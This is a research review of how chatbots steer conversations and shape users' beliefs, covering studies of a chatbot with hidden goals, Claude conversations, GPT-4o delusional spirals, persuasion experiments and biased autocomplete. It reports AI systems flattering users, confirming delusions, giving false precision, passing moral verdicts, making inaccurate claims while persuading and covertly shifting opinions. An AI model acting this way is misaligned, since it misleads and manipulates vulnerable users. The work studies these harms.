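Interviews can help separate these cases. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), Yun, Taranova and Wang built a chatbot called Day and had 22 adults (average age 24) chat with it for about a month on average in the summer of 2025. Participants typically had about nine sessions and sent 168 messages. Before each session, one language model read the participant's earlier chats and wrote a psychological profile and a set of goals for the next conversation. One goal was to understand the roots of a participant's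 guilt. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote Day's messages.

Day also followed one of two hidden strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, it kept asking about a subject even when the participant tried to avoid it. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it changed the subject often and might say it was bored. The researchers switched between the two on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both. In interviews afterwards, participants went through their own chats, read excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's strategy, its goals and what it had stored about them.

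Half the participants reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of its questions. A student of Korean literature felt pushed and said she had needed time to relax. A business student described herself as "just responding to Day, who had more control". Four participants appreciated Day's initiative, including a doctoral student who thought it asked follow-up questions much better than people do.

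An engineering student valued being redirected. She said that when she complained to ChatGPT, it agreed with her and she continued "to spiral". Day told her it was more curious about something else, which changed her train of thought.

Karnam and colleagues' rule would count the literature student as following Day every time she answered one of its questions, and the engineering student as following it if she went along with its change of subject, even though one felt pushed and the other felt helped. The rule would have put an accounting consultant in the "not followed" group because she answered Day's questions with questions of her own. She said she did this so that Day would work for her and not the other way round.

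Participants followed some of Day's suggestions outside the chat. One man went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had suggested it, and others stopped to meditate and then reported back. Day also resisted when another man tried to end a topic, replying, "Come on, that's it?" This startled him, because he was used to software that did what he wanted.

The literature student said she controlled only when a chat began and ended. During the chat, Day's questions left her no room to organise what she wanted to say. The doctors in the English recordings who asked one question after another controlled the visit in a similar way, but their patients could not end it as easily as she could end a chat.

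After seeing the hidden strategy, the literature student decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". The consultant thought it made no difference, because people can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works. Another participant had believed that Day had learned not to go too deep with them, then found out that the horizontal strategy never went deep with anyone. An analyst with only the transcript could easily make the same mistake, because Day can ask the same next question whether it is following a fixed rule or responding considerately to the user.

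Twelve participants wanted to set limits, for example by telling Day to stop probing when they were tired. One man's account suggests why a single setting would not suit everyone, or even one person all the time. He found the vertical Day more personable because it seemed to want to know more about him, but he was not always in the mood to analyse himself.

These figures cannot show how often users of ordinary assistants feel led. Yun and colleagues designed Day to pursue hidden goals and present itself as human, although participants knew they were in a chatbot study. They recruited people through personal contacts and paid them to complete eight sessions. One woman felt she had to reveal more about herself because the research concerned her values. No group used a version of Day without a strategy.

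### Follow-up suggestions for programmers

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, compared three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. Third-semester computer science students at two universities used it for four months while building a web application. One group used the unmodified chatbot as a comparison. For the second group, the software added details of the project and of what the student wanted from the conversation. The third group had a "proactive" version, which predicted questions the student might ask next, suggested better wording for prompts and gave tips.

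The researchers tracked the length and purpose of the students' conversations and surveyed the students every month. They found no major differences in how the three groups used the chatbot, and only a trend toward higher satisfaction with the proactive version.

The result gives some reassurance that suggestions need not take over a conversation, but only limited reassurance, because Wittig and colleagues deliberately kept the interventions small and their study may have missed a difference. Students also received the advice on wording together with the follow-up questions, so they may have liked the advice more than the questions.

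Unlike ChatGPT's closing offers, the suggestions also didn't oblige students to reply. A student can choose to ask a predicted question, whereas "Would you like me to draft a letter?" calls for an answer, even if many users ignore it. Students with a project to finish probably also knew more clearly what they needed next than people telling Day about their week.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

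OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, encourages follow-up questions when the model is talking to a person. The model may ask whether the problem is solved or whether the user would like more detail. Its questions should help it meet the user's interests and goals and should not be asked "merely to keep the conversation going".

Under the guidelines, the user decides when to end the chat. If a user says thank you and "Talk to you later!", the model should say goodbye, and OpenAI marks "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a violation. If the user says only that the answer makes sense and thanks the model, the approved reply is "No problem. Anything else I can help you with?" Between people, a thank-you at that point is often a step towards ending the conversation, and the other person can let it end by adding nothing new.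 The approved reply asks the user another question, though it uses "anything", the word that seemed to make it easier for American patients to say no.

Some of OpenAI's examples fit poorly with its rule against prolonging a conversation. In one, a user asks how two apps agree on a secret key for encrypted messages. The approved reply explains the method, then asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic with a tool called Wireshark. OpenAI marks another correct reply as a violation because its tone is dry. That reply ends by offering to outline the steps, which is closer to what the user asked for. But the user was curious about encryption and might enjoy using Wireshark to see it at work.

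Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also set the direction. In one example, a shop instructs its assistant to steer customers who ask about other shops towards its own products, and OpenAI approves of a reply that does so. In another, a pupil tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve a problem, and the tutor asks how the pupil would begin. Both assistants decline the user's request, but the tutor does so to help the pupil and the shop's assistant does so to help the shop. The users may not be able to see the instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow this chain of instructions even when some people might disagree with the result.

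OpenAI is stricter about its own sales and says models must not pursue revenue for the company. In its example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. All of these rules are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them.

The models have changed since Karnam and colleagues collected their data. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. On 16 March the company updated a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", and gave "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as examples.

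"If you want" may introduce a useful offer, such as a letter that would take a page to write out. With "You'll never believe", the model holds back something it could have included in the reply, so the user has to send another message to get it. This is better evidence of steering for its own sake than any offer of further work, but the donated-log study would count a reply to either phrase as "followed". The release note does not report how often such phrases appeared before or after the update.

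OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again in August 2026, and its summary of the changes does not mention follow-up questions. Since March 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show its plan at the start, so that users can redirect it while it is still working. Users who do this are steering the assistant and may have less need for an offer at the end.

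## When users hand their judgment to an assistant: evidence from Claude conversations

A user who accepts an assistant's offer to draft a complaint to their landlord has usually made the main decision, whether to complain, themselves. Some users hand over decisions of that size too. They ask an assistant whether their partner is abusive, or what to text someone they are in love with, and then act on the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

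### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that they submit because they are short of time, even though it doesn't express their view.

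A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential for one of these effects. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so every visit, even to an excellent doctor, has some potential to disempower the patient. The researchers therefore mainly counted conversations that carried a risk of these effects.

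The researchers recorded actual harm only when the chat itself contained evidence of it. For beliefs, the user had to show that they had adopted a false idea, for instance by writing "you've opened my eyes". For actions, the user had to report doing something because of Claude and regretting it.

### From 1.5 million chats to a few thousand

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyses chats without showing them to anyone. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance to the question, such as those about debugging code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual harm.

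Opus then wrote short descriptions of what the user and Claude had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The quotations in these summaries only illustrate what users wrote. A conversation analyst could do little with them, because they do not preserve the exact wording or the order of the turns.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe | Most common mechanism |
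|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | About 7,200 chats | Agreeing with what the user believes |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | About 7,900 chats | Verdicts on someone's character |
| Distorted actions | The user has Claude decide across many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 13,200 chats | Complete scripts |

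Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations (about 1,140). The researchers detected actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent (about 720) and of actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no actual distortion of value judgments.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably minimums, because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. This is convincing for actions, which count only if the user expresses regret in the same chat. It is less certain for beliefs, because the researchers checked the classifier for those against only a handful of real cases, and even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the count of something so rare.

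The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows about 9.5 per cent). The rate was roughly 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions. The rating instructions count a delegated action only if it involves the user's values, so someone who has Claude write an entire program scores "none". Someone who asks whether to apply for a job, what to put in the cover letter, what to wear to the interview and whether to follow up afterwards can score "moderate", although they may just be nervous. In one group of about 50 moderate cases, people asked for complete news articles to publish online. It is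 hard to see how this disempowers the people asking, though it may be bad for readers.

### How well the ratings hold up

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales (the three potentials and four related factors), giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The main text reports only the 96 per cent figure, which is a lenient test because, on a four-level scale, a rater who marked everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The headline rates depend on the exact boundaries between levels, since 8 per cent is the share rated moderate or above and 0.076 per cent the share rated severe.

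The check used a single human labeller, so it also can't show whether people would agree with one another. Alnasser and colleagues' two experts agreed only moderately on whether a model had kept its claim, and "severe potential for distorted value judgments" seems harder to recognise than a kept claim. The screening model introduced a smaller error in the other direction. In a separate test, it threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked moderate or severe on at least one scale.

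Anthropic studied its own product, used its own models to do the rating, and had an obvious interest in finding low rates. No other organisation could have done the study, because only Anthropic holds these conversations. The results don't seem promotional, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the work. But outsiders cannot check any of the ratings against the chats.

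The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. They apply Claude's rate to other assistants, although they expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

### Agreement, false precision and verdicts

Claude most often reinforced false beliefs by agreeing too strongly with something the user already suspected, which is an extreme form of sycophancy. It seldom invented the beliefs itself. In one group of severe cases, users said they were being followed or watched, and cited technical glitches and social media activity as evidence. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users said they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude told them this was true.

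The second most common mechanism was false precision, in which Claude is specific about something nobody can know. It might put the chance that an ex-partner will come back at 80 per cent, or predict that he will give in within seven to ten days. People usually assume that someone who gives an exact figure has measured or calculated something. Claude had nothing to measure, so the number made it sound knowledgeable without giving the user any information.

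Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what someone outside the conversation thought or felt. In Heritage's terms, those thoughts and feelings lie in that person's own territory of knowledge. Users at least knew the person, while Claude had only the user's account, yet Claude often sounded more certain than the user.

Claude also passed moral judgment on absent partners, relatives and colleagues. It called them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in some chats it divided the blame for a quarrel into percentages. In one group of conversations about marriages, when users expressed mixed feelings or added facts in their spouse's favour, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse, which left them little they could say to challenge its judgment.

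Some of those spouses may well have been abusive, and a user who describes violence at home may need someone to call it abuse. The ratings can't separate these cases from the others, because Claude and the model that rated the chat had only the user's account.

Users most often handed over judgment about their actions by relying on Claude for complete scripts. Some asked what to say before nearly every message to a person they were attracted to. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the timing ("wait 3-4 hours"), and users reported back for the next instruction. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The next turn in the chat is especially weak evidence here, because the turn that mattered was in the user's conversation with the recipient.

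### Who starts it

Users usually started these exchanges. In the conversations about value judgments, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that people were "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and that Claude went along with it instead of redirecting them.

The wording of a question can make one answer easier to give, as when a doctor asks "Any fevers?". "Am I crazy?" favours the answer no, because people usually respond to self-criticism by disagreeing, and a friend would say "of course you're not". But if the user has just said that the neighbours are spying on them, "you're not crazy" also seems to confirm the spying. The user's wording makes that reassurance easier to give, but it doesn't make Claude add that the evidence is "100% certain".

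"Voluntarily" is also a stronger word than the data support. Some of these users were in acute crisis, and a summary of their messages cannot show how freely they chose. Claude's replies also affected what users asked next. In most of the conversations about beliefs, the potential for distortion grew over the conversation. A user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user treated the confirmation as new evidence for a larger claim. In conversations about value judgments and actions, that potential more often stayed at the same level, with the user returning for a ruling on the next message or quarrel.

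### Placing the assistant above oneself

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or complete isolation, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment, in which the user might treat Claude as a spouse, appeared in 1 in 1,200. Severe dependency, in which the user could not get through the day without Claude, appeared in 1 in 2,500. Authority projection was the rarest, at 1 in 3,900.

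Authority projection occurs when a user places the assistant above themselves. In a mild case, the user tells Claude "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly ranks Claude's judgment above their own. In a severe case, the user submits to Claude as a master, parent or god. Some users called Claude "Master" or "Daddy" and asked permission to sleep.

Under the rating instructions, only explicit statements of this kind count. A user who asks twenty times what to do and obeys every time scores "none" unless they also say that Claude knows better. A conversation analyst would object that people mostly show whose authority they accept by how they act. Patients, for example, defer to a doctor by answering questions and waiting for the diagnosis, and rarely say "your judgment is above mine". The rate of 1 in 3,900 therefore measures how often users declare their submission,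 and it probably misses most of those who treat Claude as the one who knows without saying so.

The authority projection ratings also include cases that don't belong. Among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude's most common role was expert or mentor. The second most common was servant, with the user as master, which the rating instructions excluded. Other cases involved role-play, or computer code with comments like "Problem solved, my master". Authority projection was also the only factor with more severe ratings than moderate ones, perhaps because a title such as "Master" is enough to prompt a severe rating, whatever the user means by it.

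Conversations with stronger amplifying factors more often had moderate or severe potential for harm and more often showed actual harm. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual harm. These links are plausible, but the same model rated both the factors and the harm from the same text, so a user who writes "I trust you, tell me what to do" provides evidence for both.

### Users liked these conversations

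Claude users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues assessed about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that had such feedback. Overall, 80 per cent of the users' ratings were positive. For all three kinds of potential, the share was higher in conversations where the potential was moderate or severe.

Companies that train models on such ratings may reward the behaviour. But the comparison pools all the months, which weakens it. Positive ratings rose from about 74 per cent in late 2024 to about 83 per cent a year later, while conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common. Those conversations would therefore have had somewhat better ratings than average even if users had no preference for them, which could explain a gap of a few percentage points.

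Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. This is nearly true by definition, because the group included only users who expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. This finding is more informative because it suggests that they had not noticed anything wrong, and that a thumbs up does not rule out this kind of harm.

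The researchers then tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed in either direction. Training an assistant with this preference model would therefore not have encouraged the behaviour much or reliably removed it.

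Some of the published examples give reason to doubt the labels. In one, a parent writes that a three-year-old is having a tantrum "RIGHT NOW" because the television is off, and asks what to do. Both replies advise keeping it off and suggest what to say, but one gives plain instructions while the other adds "you know your kid and your situation best". The researchers' grader, another language model, marked the reply with plain instructions as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it higher, at 1.25 against 0.56. Many parents would probably choose that reply too, and be no worse off. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was noisy and sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently because of such phrases.

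### A rise in 2025

In the conversations with feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The sharp rise came shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but the increase continued over several months. If new models were the only cause, the change should have appeared almost at once.

Users shifted towards personal subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues offer several other explanations without choosing between them. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback. As the models made fewer obvious mistakes, users may also have submitted fewer complaints about bad code, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Because people who leave feedback differ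 from other users, the trend might not hold for Claude conversations in general.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

The Claude study covers a vast number of conversations but analyzes each one separately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came to the study through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

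A language model labelled each message using 28 codes. It marked 15.5 per cent of users' messages as delusional and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. Chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of messages. The model's labels agreed moderately with those of the human majority (a kappa of 0.57), about as closely as the human coders agreed with one another.

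Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, but they counted summarising what the user had said as one of those signs. Chatbots did this in 36 per cent of messages, and doctors do it too. A summary becomes a problem when it enlarges the user's idea, and the researchers did notice chatbots rephrasing a user's remark and then extending it into a discovery.

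These logs fit the pattern in the Claude study, in which users bring an idea and the assistant inflates it. Some users also wrote messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one chat to the next, and checked each time that it was still the same one. A rater who saw only one of those chats would have missed most of what happened.

The logs cannot show how common such spirals are, because the researchers left out histories without signs of delusion. They also cannot show what keeps people talking. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but such messages may prolong a chat or come from people who were already absorbed in it.

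Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appear to be largely the same logs to ask who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with every turn. They estimated this separately for four routes:

| Influence of earlier messages | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
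|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A delusional message from the user very strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly disappeared after two or three turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply. This makes sense because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues. It also reflects how often the chatbots endorsed delusions, which they did in 28.6 per cent of their messages, compared with 15.3 per cent of the users'.

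A model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo people who would have developed the same delusions anyway, but does not refute it. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on the same theory, each message will help predict the next, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Mehta and colleagues say that their method cannot prove causation, and that an experiment designed to produce delusions would be unethical. Their labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

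The main lesson for the Claude study is that users can start handing over their judgment and the assistant can then keep the pattern going. A safeguard that checks only whether an assistant resists a strange idea when it first comes up would miss the assistant's later role. *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer models continue 589 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the models still showed behaviours typical of the spirals. An older chatbot had often already agreed with the user in these histories, so the test is better evidence of whether a model can pull out of a spiral than of whether it would have entered one.

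## Experiments on whether talking with an assistant changes beliefs

Researchers use experiments to estimate what people would have believed without talking to an assistant, which they cannot learn from the chat logs of people with delusions. They ask people how strongly they hold a belief, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some of them to discuss it with an assistant and the rest to a comparison group, and ask everyone again. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in the later ratings is good evidence that the conversation caused it.

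The comparison group matters because ratings change on their own. Someone who rates a belief at 95 on a whim will probably choose a lower number the second time, whatever happens in between.

### Assistants that argue for a position

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated a political statement and then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to a particular side. They could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. When the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible, participants ended 8.3 points closer to its side than a group that had no such conversation. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per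 cent of its original effect remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people moved towards the candidate they had liked less after three to five rounds of chat. The shifts were much larger than those typical of political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

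In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched British participants with either an AI or a person, without telling them which. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI shifted opinions by about 14 points, members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 points after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

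An average of 14 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also persuaded people to give an average of about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers had, but four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

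Changes in belief about conspiracy theories seem to last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that the effect in their earlier experiments was essentially unchanged after two months. One possible reason is that someone who learns why the flag on the moon stuck out can remember the explanation, whereas people hear new arguments about taxation every week. None of these studies tested this possibility.

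### Facts, rapport and taking turns

*Just the Facts* is the most direct attempt to find out which part of a conversation does the work. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and then GPT-4 argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
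|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, which changed people's beliefs much less. The version that only informed people had about the same effect as the standard conversation, though it contained far less rapport-building.

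These results show that evidence and reasoning matter a great deal, but they don't rule out other influences. With about 130 people in each variant, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate contribution from rapport. The "no evidence" instruction also removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

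A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, compared a full dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant's belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect (margin of error 58 to 101 per cent). Most of the effect therefore did not depend on taking turns, which counts against the view that a conversation's power lies in its sequences.

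Conversation had a clearer advantage in the British political experiments. With GPT-4o, it was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52 per cent more persuasive. So the message achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, which is within the margin of error of the conspiracy result. The remaining third may not come from turn-taking itself, because seven exchanges leave room for many more arguments than 200 words do.

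The comparison with debaters helps to separate the effect of how much is said from the effect of taking turns. The debaters typically wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write them, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that wrote about as much as the debaters, at about the same speed. People stayed for just as many turns, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

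The experiment is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could say in the time available, though the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies together. Under these limits, participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their sense of being understood fell by about 7 points, so the limits affected more than the information participants received.

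The number of claims also predicted persuasion across the groups of human and AI persuaders. This may be because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The brief conversations in *Just the Facts* had half as many words and a third fewer claims than the standard ones, yet they reduced belief at least as much. This doesn't fit well with a simple rule that more words or claims persuade people more. The topics may explain the difference, since one good counterargument can be enough to refute a conspiracy theory, while few people hold a view on immigration for a single reason. The brief conversations also still contained about 18 claims, more than the slowed-down AI made.

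In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised some models by giving them the participant's earlier opinion and reasons, and others by training them on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, and no method added more than one point. But a model without this information can still read and answer what the user writes, so the experiments tested the effect of extra information about the user and provide little evidence about how much it helps to respond to what someone has just said.

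### Whether sounding certain matters

An assistant can make the same claim with "perhaps" or with "definitely". If epistemic stance affects belief, the choice of word should change how strongly users believe the claim.

The persuasion experiments offer only indirect evidence on how expressed certainty affects people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues counted hedges, which weaken a claim, and boosters and maximisers, which strengthen it. The AI used fewer of all three than the human persuaders did, and controlling for this difference did not reduce its advantage. They contrast this with Schoenegger and colleagues' finding that the use of maximisers helped explain why a language model was more persuasive than paid humans. Neither finding comes from randomly assigned wording, so the effect of certainty may be confounded with the effects of everything else in the message.

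In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned whether and how an AI system expressed doubt. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Who appears to have the doubt may therefore affect how much people rely on the answer.

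Length can have a similar effect to confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an answer more when it came with a longer explanation, even if the extra length did not improve accuracy. This fits the idea that people treat longer arguments as stronger.

However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Landes and colleagues varied the quality of an AI's reasons for its moral advice, people seldom adopted badly justified advice.

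These studies measure whether people rely on an answer or advice, not whether a conversation changes a belief they already held. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* shows how researchers could vary several practices independently. A language model wrote counterarguments to people's political opinions, and the researchers randomly varied features such as evidence and a respectful tone. They generated each part separately so that asking the model for respect would not also change the evidence. But participants saw only one reply, apparently from another social media user, and did not talk with an assistant.

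None of these experiments measures belief before and after a conversation with an assistant while varying a single conversational practice and keeping the claims the same. An experimenter could, for example, compare a bare correction with the same correction preceded by "You're right that it used to close at six". Without such tests, a conversation analyst who finds that an assistant concedes, hedges or claims expertise cannot tell how much that practice changed the user's mind.

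### More persuasive, less accurate

Filling a conversation with claims can make those claims less accurate. Of the roughly 467,000 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked in the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but the accurate share of its claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

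The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate claims and adds false ones.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries despite instructions to be truthful, Nature Asia reports.

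Users are poorly placed to notice false claims. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Erdal's users caught errors mainly when they already knew the answer or could see that a link was dead, and in an argument about government policy most people have neither advantage.

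### Influence the user did not ask for

Unlike the assistants in all these experiments, which give the user a visible argument to resist, a writing tool can influence people without seeming to argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey of their own attitudes leaned towards that side.

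A larger experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, with more than 2,500 participants, extended this to subjects such as the death penalty. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Views also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Most participants did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed.

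One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing the opinion down. This would fit the study's finding, reported in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. But it does not easily explain why people who rejected every suggestion also changed their opinions. They may have taken the suggestions as a sign of what others think, or spent longer considering one side.

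Sycophancy is a less deliberate kind of slant. *Who's in Charge?* could not determine from its logs how Claude's verdicts on absent partners and relatives affected users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by asking 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with an assistant for eight rounds. The assistant affirmed the actions of roughly half the participants but not those of the rest.

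Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still considered its replies better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a description of an invented conflict and a single AI reply. The difference in how right they felt was about twice as large, and it held whether the reply sounded human or machine-like.

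The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and focused less on their point of view. This suggests how an assistant could influence someone without saying anything false. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister and the assistant discusses only the user's feelings, the sister's reasons may never come up.

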